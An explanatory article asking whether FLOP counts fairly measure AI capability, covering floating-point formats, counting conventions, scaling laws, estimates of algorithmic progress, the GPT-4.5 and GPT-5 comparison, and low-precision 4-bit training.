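# Is FLOP throughput a fair proxy for AI capability across analog and digital hardware?

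## What does a FLOP count measure, and why is it used for AI?

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in floating-point form. AI researchers count FLOPs to measure how much computing went into a model, and chip makers use FLOPs per second to describe a chip's speed. Forecasters have applied the same unit to the human brain, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written it into their rules on AI. These comparisons assume that one operation is worth about the same on any machine. That assumption is weakest for analog hardware, which computes with physical quantities such as electric current and contains no floating-point numbers.

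### Floating-point numbers and operations

Floating-point form is scientific notation for computers. Each number has a sign, some significant digits and an exponent that fixes where the point goes. The textbook chapter *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002) writes this as

$$y = \pm m \times \beta^{e-t}$$

where *m* is a whole number that holds the significant digits, β is the base (2 in nearly all computers), *e* is the exponent and *t* is the precision, meaning how many digits *m* may have. Suppose *t* is five binary digits, so that *m* can be at most 31. Then 6.25 fits exactly, as 25 × 2⁻². The number 6.3 does not fit, and the computer stores 6.25 in its place. With a larger exponent the same five digits can stand for 25 × 2⁴⁰, about 27 trillion, though the gaps between neighbouring numbers have grown in proportion. AI chips use several such formats, with different numbers of bits, and the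 differences matter when one digital chip is set against another.

What counts as a single operation is partly a matter of convention. A slide in the Netlib archive of numerical software counts an addition, a multiplication or a comparison as 1, a division or a square root as 4, and a logarithm as 8. Other conventions count a square root as 1. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the text of the EU's AI Act before the amendments of July 2026, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The usual counts leave out assignments, which store a value under a name. These differences rarely change the total for a neural network by much, because almost all the arithmetic is multiplication and addition.

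### A matrix multiplication by hand

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two of them, one takes each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the entries pair by pair and adds up the products:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 2\\ 0.5 & 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 4\\ 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5 & 7\\ 4 & 3.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The 5 at the top left is (1.5 × 2) + (2 × 1), which takes two multiplications and one addition. Each of the other three entries takes the same number of each, so the whole product takes 8 multiplications and 4 additions, or 12 operations.

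A chip usually does this calculation by keeping a running sum, which starts at zero, and repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to the sum. Each repetition is called a multiply-accumulate, and the example needs eight of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the agency that runs US export controls on chips, says the industry convention is to count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The example then counts as 16 operations instead of 12, because each of the four sums begins with an extra addition to zero.

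The strict and conventional FLOP counts are nearly equal for matrices of realistic size. Multiplying an *M* × *K* matrix by a *K* × *N* matrix takes *MN*(2*K* − 1) FLOPs by the strict count and 2*MNK* by the conventional one. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* uses the conventional formula. In one of its examples, all three dimensions are 8,192, which gives about 1.1 trillion FLOPs, and the two formulas differ by less than 0.01%.

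Counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation where others count two is a bigger problem, because it halves the total. Numerical analysts in the late 1970s used "flop" to mean a multiplication and an addition together, and many modern chips perform both in a single instruction. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, counts two operations to match chip makers' data sheets. Its paper *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers (programs that measure what other programs do) still count one.

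A FLOP count also depends on whether it includes the operations the calculation requires or those the chip performs. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, divide a large matrix into tiles of fixed size and do the arithmetic for a whole tile even when most of it lies beyond the matrix's edge. In an example from NVIDIA, a slightly larger matrix requires 0.39% more operations, but the chip executes 1.5 times as many. *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation for MaxText, a software library for training language models, defines a model's FLOPs as those its computations require, regardless of implementation or hardware. Under that definition, two different chips that train the same model in the same way get the same count, however many extra operations each performs.

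### Totals, rates and peak throughput

A FLOP count measures an amount of arithmetic, as kilometres measure distance. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate, like kilometres per hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a GPU that can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that rate, it would complete 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in a week. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs done by all the chips in its training run.

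The abbreviation "FLOPS" can mean either a total or a rate, since the final letter can stand for a plural or for "per second". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes thresholds for training as operations per second but lists values, such as 10²⁶, that only make sense as totals. A commenter on the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* corrects the units in a comparison between the language model GPT-3 and the brain. After the correction, and on the figures assumed there, GPT-3's training used as much computing as a brain does in about 100 days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments might pause AI development, mentions limits on both quantities, 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the capacity of a computing cluster and 10²⁵ FLOPs for a training run. A cluster at the first limit, running at full capacity,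 would reach the second in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Since the total is the product of speed, number of chips and time, it can grow through any of them. An Epoch AI analysis splits the growth in training compute, about 4.2 times a year, into chips that are 1.4 times as fast, 1.7 times as many chips and runs 1.5 times as long. (These multiply to about 3.6. Epoch AI puts the shortfall down to gaps in the records, which fall in different places for each factor.)

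The speed on a chip's data sheet is its peak throughput, the rate it could reach with every unit busy. This rate can be calculated from the chip's design. The reference page *peak FLOPS* does this for NVIDIA's H100, which has 528 matrix units that each do 512 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles a second. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations gives about 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. NVIDIA doubles the figure for matrices in which two of every four values are zero, although the chip skips multiplications by those zeros and does no extra arithmetic.

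Real programs fall well short of the peak because arithmetic units sit idle until numbers arrive from memory or other chips. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of the peak, according to *Estimation*, part of the documentation for Epoch AI's database.

### Integer operations and TOPS

Some of a neural network's arithmetic can use integers instead of floating-point numbers. Integers have evenly spaced values and no exponent, so the circuits that multiply them are smaller. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) describes a chip that Google built to exploit this. Virtually all training at the time used floating point, but for inference (running a finished model), engineers could usually round the numbers to 8-bit integers and still get good enough results. An 8-bit integer multiplication could take a sixth of the energy and a sixth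 of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one.

The chip had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units for 8-bit integers and ran at 700 million clock cycles a second. Each unit did two operations per cycle, for a total of about 92 trillion operations a second. Because these were not floating-point operations, Jouppi and colleagues gave the figure in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, which can count whatever kind of operation the maker chooses. Their table comparing chips lists 92 for this chip under 8-bit integers and 2.8 for a single processor of NVIDIA's K80 card under floating point. Outside such tables, the distinction is easily lost. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that a data sheet may report twice the multiply-accumulate rate as either TOPS or FLOPS.

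### Digital and analog hardware

Every chip so far has been digital. Digital hardware represents values by a few separated signal levels and restores the signal to one of them at each step. In a pocket calculator a wire carries either a low voltage, for 0, or a high one, for 1, and if the voltage has drifted a little, the next circuit pushes it back to the nearer level. (This signal restoration is the reason why digital errors stay small, and it needs a section of its own.)

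Analog hardware represents values by continuous physical quantities such as current, charge or light intensity. A slide rule, for example, uses length. It marks numbers at distances proportional to their logarithms, so a user can multiply 2 by 3 by laying one length after the other and reading the number at the end. The rule has no significand or exponent, and the precision of the answer depends on how finely the scale is engraved and how well the user can see it.

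### Why people count operations

A FLOP count suits neural networks because they do so much matrix multiplication. In a fully connected layer, a basic component of these networks, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. A layer with *N* inputs and *M* outputs has *N* × *M* weights. Each weight is used in one multiply-accumulate, so the layer performs about two FLOPs per weight every time data passes through it. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and requires about four more FLOPs per weight. As a rule of thumb, training a language model therefore takes about six FLOPs per parameter (mostly weights) for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text.

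An outsider can therefore estimate a model's training compute from its published design. Epoch AI does this for the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture behind today's language models. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token for the forward pass. Multiplying by 3 to include the backward pass, by 25,000 tokens per batch and by 300,000 batches gives 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The rule of thumb gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ for the model's 213 million parameters. This is too high because about 62 million of those parameters are in look-up tables, which involve no arithmetic.

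Developers often keep a model's design secret, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) observes that those behind most well-known commercial models do not disclose their FLOPs. An estimate can then start from the hardware. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of work by V100 chips. A V100 has a peak of 125 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, and if the run achieved 30% of that, the total was 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Epoch AI guessed both the 16-bit format and the 30%. Because of such guesses, it gives its figures error bars of a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models and a factor of 31 for "speculative" ones such as GPT-4. A cloud company has less to guess because it bills for chips by the hour and can total what a customer has used, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out.

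Regulators may care more about getting a measure early than about its accuracy. A model cannot be tested before it is trained, but a developer who has settled on a design and a quantity of data can calculate the training compute before the run begins, and has a strong financial incentive to do so. Heim and Koessler give this as one reason to use training compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They also argue that the measure is hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a limit without changing the method will generally get a weaker model.

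### The claims behind the count

That last argument concerns capability, which is what a system can do, measured by its success on stated tasks. A FLOP count measures arithmetic and contains no information about tasks, so people who infer capability from it rely on further claims. These are easy to mistake for a single claim, but each can be false even if the others are true.

One assumption is that FLOPs are interchangeable among digital chips, so 10²⁵ FLOPs on one chip are equivalent to 10²⁵ on another. Epoch AI's database follows this assumption. It applies no multiplier for numerical precision, and for some older models it records integer operations in the same column as floating-point ones. Heim and Koessler likewise define training compute as a number of operations, without specifying whether these are floating-point or integer.

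Another claim is that an analog operation can be converted into FLOPs. Anyone who puts an analog chip on the same chart as a digital one has to decide which physical event counts as an operation and how many FLOPs it is worth. For example, one movement of a slide rule performs one multiplication to about three digits. It could count as one FLOP, as one low-precision FLOP, or as something with no fixed conversion to FLOPs, and the right choice may depend on what the user wants the answer for. Brain activity is even harder to convert, because nobody designed the brain to multiply.

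The final claim is that equal FLOP counts mean equal capability. This could fail even if all hardware were identical, because two teams can use the same number of FLOPs on the same chips with better or worse methods. Few people defend the claim in so strict a form. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls a model's total FLOP count "a proxy for its potential capabilities", Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* rejects it as insufficient to determine what a model can do. The disagreement is over how closely the count tracks capability, which can be measured first on digital hardware alone, where no conversion from analog is needed.

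## How closely does compute track capability when all the hardware is digital?

Training compute predicts performance well when one developer trains a series of models by the same method. It predicts much less well across developers and years, where two models with equal FLOP counts can differ in performance as much as if one had used tens of times more compute. All of these models ran on digital chips, so analog hardware did not cause the mismatch.

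### Scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in ten every time, its loss is 2.3. At one in two, the loss is 0.69. (The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.) In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, training data and compute. Researchers call such a relationship a scaling law. For compute *C*, a common form is

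$$L(C) = L_0 + aC^{-b}$$

where *L*₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss shrinks as a power of compute.

The exponent *b* is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured 0.093 in experiments with small models. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. In 2022, a DeepMind team using different training text and a different tokenizer found an exponent of 0.154, at which halving the loss takes about 90 times the compute. Either way the decline is regular, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents scaling laws as a planning tool. A developer can estimate how much a model would gain from twice the training data before paying for the run.

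The rule of thumb of six FLOPs per parameter per token gives the compute itself:

$$C = 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, the model that the DeepMind team trained, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so

$$C = 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

A model with ten times the parameters and a tenth of the data would have the same *C*, but it would not be as good. In the DeepMind team's formula, one part of the loss shrinks only with parameters and another only with data, so adding more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other indefinitely. The team concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan's recipe had put more of the compute into parameters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, a developer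 still following Kaplan's recipe would have needed 3.7 times the compute to get the same result, for training runs of the size then common.

### From loss to test scores

Researchers measure capability with tests rather than loss. Test scores range from 0% to 100%, and as compute grows they tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat while the test is too hard, steep in the middle and flat again near the top.

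Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted such a curve to 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They used scores from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and calculated compute as 6*ND*. Among models from the same developer and period, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. On average, a model scoring 50% would rise to 69%, and one scoring 90% would rise to 95%.

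Individual models varied widely around this average. Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across the whole sample. That figure somewhat understates how closely compute tracks scores, because 770 of the leaderboard's entries were versions of 211 base models. Versions of the same base model usually had the same compute figure, so compute could not explain the differences in their scores. But the scatter was also large among models from the ten biggest or best-known developers. After allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, and that the ratio was 186 on a mathematics test.

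Compute mattered more among the very best models. The top score rose from 30% in the first period, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 85% in the last, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues calculate that a 5,000-fold increase in compute was enough to account for the whole rise. Their calculation relies on an outside estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs for GPT-4.5, which is probably much too high. A blog post, *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's compute for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI considers similar to GPT-4. Together these suggest about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for GPT-4.5, a twenty-fifth of the outside estimate. Using that figure in the fitted formula, compute still accounts for about 70% of the rise. Mertens and colleagues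 also repeated their analysis without the outside estimates, and compute remained the main driver at the frontier.

Epoch AI inferred its compute figure for Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores. That is reasonable when nothing better is available, but we can't use such figures to test whether compute predicts scores, because they were derived by assuming that it does.

### One scale for many tests

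A single benchmark can only separate models within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and an AI model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method on a different numerical scale.

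The fit uses no compute data, yet the resulting capabilities rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ho and colleagues measured the slope in three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which Meta trained at several sizes with a single recipe. Ten times the compute added 0.39 units of capability on average, ranging from 0.28 to 0.46 across generations. For comparison, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest effort setting, 2.65.

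GPT-4.5 is a good test of this relationship because OpenAI built it largely by scaling up pre-training. In the blog post on pre-training, a trend fitted to eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, was used to predict the performance of a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 matched or slightly exceeded that prediction. This agrees with the capabilities calculated by Ho and colleagues, in which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gain of 0.49 units over GPT-4, compared with the 0.39 that their average slope predicts.

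### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

The relationship shifts as methods improve. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that accuracy on two benchmarks rose with compute, but also that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperformed older ones with the same compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Published estimates of it differ widely:

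| Source | Models | What counts as equal capability | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 2012–2023, pre-training only | Equal loss on text | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without those known to learn from a larger model | Equal capability across 38 benchmarks | About 6× (range 1–50×) |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 2023–2025, including later training stages | Equal score on an index of 10 benchmarks | 16× to 60× |

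Comparisons of FLOP counts from different years depend heavily on which estimate is used. A run of 10²⁴ FLOPs today would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs from two years ago at the lowest rate, and one of 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs at the highest.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 3× estimate covers only pre-training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also counted gains from post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. It estimated "catch-up", or how quickly other developers can reach a capability that somebody has already demonstrated. Latecomers have an advantage because they know the goal is reachable and can train on the output of the model that reached it first. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models trained this way because they wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final training run, and a model that learns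 from another also benefits from compute used outside that run.

Ho and colleagues and MIRI also calculated their estimates differently. Ho and colleagues applied the slope of capability against compute from the Llama models to other models, and attributed any capability that compute could not explain to better methods. The result depends heavily on which Llama models supply the slope. Llama and Llama 2 give 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20×, a difference they cannot explain. MIRI instead drew a line, for each level of capability, through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. These lines gave rates from 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16× and a subjectively weighted average of nearly 60×.

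The 30,000× figure clearly overstates the real rate of invention, partly because the first model in the data to reach that level was Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* acknowledges that nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. The trend is still steep without Grok 3. MIRI's own overall estimate is 20× a year, with a range of 2× to 200×. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post, reviews these and other studies and gives its author's personal best guess of 10×, with a range of 2× to 50×. The evidence doesn't seem to support a much more precise estimate.

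Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. Several sources give 3× or 4× a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that one of them measures the cost of running models, while the others measure the cost of training them.

### Better methods and better data

All three estimates treat progress as one multiplier that applies to every training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training Transformers alongside LSTMs, the standard type of network before Transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. The researchers extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, added other known improvements, and estimated a total gain of 3,360× since 2012, or about 2.1× a year. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the gain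 over the same period may have been as little as 20×. The Transformer and the better balance between parameters and data account for 88% of the large-scale gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, there is no fixed ratio between the capability a FLOP yielded in 2012 and in 2023, even on identical chips. It also means that a developer who only trains bigger Transformers each year will appear to make rapid algorithmic progress when its models are compared with LSTMs, and none when they are compared with other Transformers. The weak point is the extrapolation from laboratory-sized models to real ones, which *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes spans about five orders of magnitude.

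The progress may instead come mostly from better data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he thought changes in architecture and training method were beginning to contribute more. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter them heavily and add text written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they care about. A September 2026 experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in public datasets since 2019, and concluded that data contributed more. It also warns against concluding that the work on models was unimportant.

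Filtering alone probably cannot explain the larger estimates. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency. Learning from a larger model, known as distillation, can save much more. *The least understood driver* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of a model called BERT with 3% of the compute. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, and the saving disappears if one counts the compute for both. Developers do not always disclose distillation, so an outsider who sees a surprisingly capable small model often cannot tell whether its maker found a better method or distilled a larger model.

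### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times the training compute of the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOPs of pre-training to continue the pattern. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

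GPT-5 was nevertheless the better model, especially at coding and search. Ho and colleagues put it 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. On their average slope, a developer would need about 28 times as much compute to achieve that gain through compute alone. The slopes for individual Llama generations give multiples between 16 and 106.

Epoch AI attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that this lets a developer cut pre-training compute to about a tenth and get the same performance. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to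 pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The factor of ten is rough and varies between benchmarks.

SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* goes further and claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, one pre-training run supported capabilities from 1.77 (GPT-4o) to 2.65 (GPT-5), a range nearly as wide as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

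The comparison covers only the final training run, not the many experiments OpenAI also runs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expects training compute to start growing again, because scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total only while it was a small share of it.

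Ranking models by training compute correctly places GPT-4.5 above GPT-4, which used much the same method, but it puts GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the wrong order, after the method changed. More training compute reliably gives a better model only within one family of methods at one time.

### Compute spent on answers

Part of GPT-5's advantage comes from the compute it uses while answering, which training totals leave out. A model does about two FLOPs per parameter for each token it writes. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 7 × 10¹³ FLOPs for a 500-token answer and 7 × 10¹⁵, a hundred times as much, for a 50,000-token chain of reasoning. Training Chinchilla still took as much compute as 84 million of these chains.

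The tokens a model generates while reasoning can change its score considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without reasoning, and a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* notes that it scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning and 41 without. Most developers now offer several such settings, so the same amount of training compute can correspond to several levels of capability.

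This also inflates the estimates of algorithmic progress. MIRI checked its result on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, came seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length, and although each token costs about the same, it uses so many more that it is more expensive to run, which offsets some of the saving in training. This matters a good deal when comparing efficiency, though MIRI thinks it matters little for judging dangerous capabilities, since even a long answer is cheap in absolute terms.

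### The missing figures for 2026

Most of this evidence stops in 2025. When Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index, it said that compute data were much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and that has not obviously improved. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the LifeArchitect website, which supplied the doubtful figure for GPT-4.5, reserves the parameter and token counts on its page *GPT-6* for institutional clients, so the public cannot even calculate 6*ND* from its guesses. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", from Anthropic, and possibly also OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That estimate is too uncertain to plot against a capability score. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each of the largest developers uses for research, training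 and inference, but not how much went into any one model.

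## Is a FLOP on one digital chip worth a FLOP on another?

The comparisons in the previous section treated a FLOP on one digital chip as equal to a FLOP on any other. This is usually accurate to within a factor of two or three for large training runs. For text generation, comparing chips by peak throughput can be wrong by a factor of eight, even within one NVIDIA product line. The errors come from differences in numerical precision, memory speed and how much of the time the arithmetic units sit idle.

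### Number formats

Floating-point formats differ in how many bits they give to the exponent and to the fraction, which holds the significant digits. More exponent bits give a wider range of sizes, and more fraction bits put neighbouring numbers closer together.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | H100 peak (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 67 |
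| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 989 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 989 |
| FP8 (one of two versions) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1,979 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | not supported |

The peaks come from the H100 data sheet by NVIDIA, without the doubling for matrices that are half zeros.

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits per number. FP16 is more precise, with about 3.3 decimal digits compared with BF16's 2.4, but values in training often overflow its narrow range. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends BF16 for language models.

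Sixteen bits are still too coarse for updating the weights during training. In BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If a training step should raise a weight of 1 by 0.001, the sum rounds back to 1 and the update is lost. Developers therefore keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights and use shorter formats for the matrix multiplications.

In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, a 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or the negative of one of these. To represent other values, the format gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale. Suppose a block contains 0.3, −1.2, 2.6 and 9, and 9 is its largest value. The chip chooses a scale of 1.5, so that 9 becomes 6, then divides the other numbers by 1.5 and rounds them to the nearest permitted values. Multiplying by the scale again gives 0, −1.5, 2.25 and 9, so rounding has changed every one of these numbers except 9.

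### An exchange rate for bits

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to work out how much model quality each bit buys. They trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and found that rounding had much the same effect as removing parameters. If the whole model uses *P* bits, its effective number of parameters is roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,(1 - e^{-P/\gamma})^3$$

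where γ is a constant fitted to the data. The cube is there because rounding affects the weights, the values that pass between layers and the values that the model's attention mechanism stores. Kumar and colleagues also adjusted the usual rule for training compute, 6*ND*, so that an operation costs less when its numbers are shorter:

$$C = \tfrac{6}{16}\,NDP$$

If compute is measured as operations multiplied by bit length, as in the US export-control measure for chips, an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. A developer with a fixed compute budget can then choose between a smaller, more precise model and a larger, less precise one. According to the fit, the best choice is 7 to 8 bits at any budget, and training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large.

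Another of their results undermines the FLOP count more directly. Developers often train a model in 16 bits, then round its weights to make it cheaper to run. The harm from this rounding grew with the amount of training data, until spending more FLOPs on training made the rounded model, which is the one people use, less capable.

Kumar and colleagues ran small experiments, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to integer formats, measured only loss, and kept the architecture fixed, although developers often adapt it to low precision. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula fits low-bit floating-point training poorly. *QuEST* (2025) used a better training method and moved the optimum to about 4 bits. The worth of an operation therefore depends on the training method as well as the number of bits.

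### Training in 4 bits

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) shows how much methods for 4-bit training have improved. The recipe keeps about 15% of the network in higher precision, mostly in the last layers. It rounds some numbers up or down at random, so that 2.4 becomes 3 in 40% of cases and 2 in the rest, and the errors average out. It also mixes some blocks of numbers by adding and subtracting them, which spreads out unusually large values before rounding. The resulting model scored 62.58% on the MMLU-Pro exam, against 62.62% for the same model trained in 8-bit precision. Its average coding score was 56.7%, against 59.5% for the 8-bit model, a gap NVIDIA suspects was partly noise in the tests.

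Other groups have since varied the recipe. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, found that the high-precision layers are essential. Without them, training of an 8-billion-parameter model broke down after about 300 billion tokens. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extended 4-bit arithmetic to attention and to the optimizer, which updates the weights. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, focused on speed.

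The largest run is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token. By the 6*ND* rule, its pre-training took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Epoch AI's method would give the same figure for a run done entirely in 16 bits.

| Source | Parameters | Training tokens | Compared with | Extra loss in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
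| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit | Under 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 32 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | 16-bit | Under 0.81% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | 16-bit | 0.84% |
| Hu | 8 billion | 160 billion | 16-bit | 0.87% to 2.11%, by recipe |
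| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | 16-bit, in short branches | Under 0.4% on average |

The shorter runs deserve less weight, because Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. The Ultra figure is also indirect. NVIDIA switched copies of the half-trained model to 16 bits for 74 billion tokens and measured how much the loss improved. This takes less compute than training a second model from scratch, but it may miss damage that builds up over a whole run. Still, the gap seems to shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) found the same trend in a series of small models, although some gap remained. Much of this evidence comes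 from NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

Loss falls so slowly with compute that even a 1% gap may matter. Suppose a 16-bit model has a loss of 2.0, of which 0.3 is reducible. A 4-bit model with 1% more loss has a loss of 2.02, of which 0.32 is reducible. With the two scaling exponents from the previous section, closing that gap takes between 1.5 and 2 times the compute. Closing a 0.4% gap takes 1.2 to 1.3 times the compute. The 0.3 is only illustrative, and these multiples would be smaller if more of the loss were reducible.

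The penalty seems smaller when measured by test scores. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA tried switching from 4-bit to 8-bit training near the end of the run. Loss improved, but no test score showed a lasting gain. Running a finished model in 4 bits also appears to reduce scores only slightly. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), one model scored 52.2% on a software-engineering test in both 16 and 4 bits, although its score on a test of command-line work fell from 24.4% to 22.1%.

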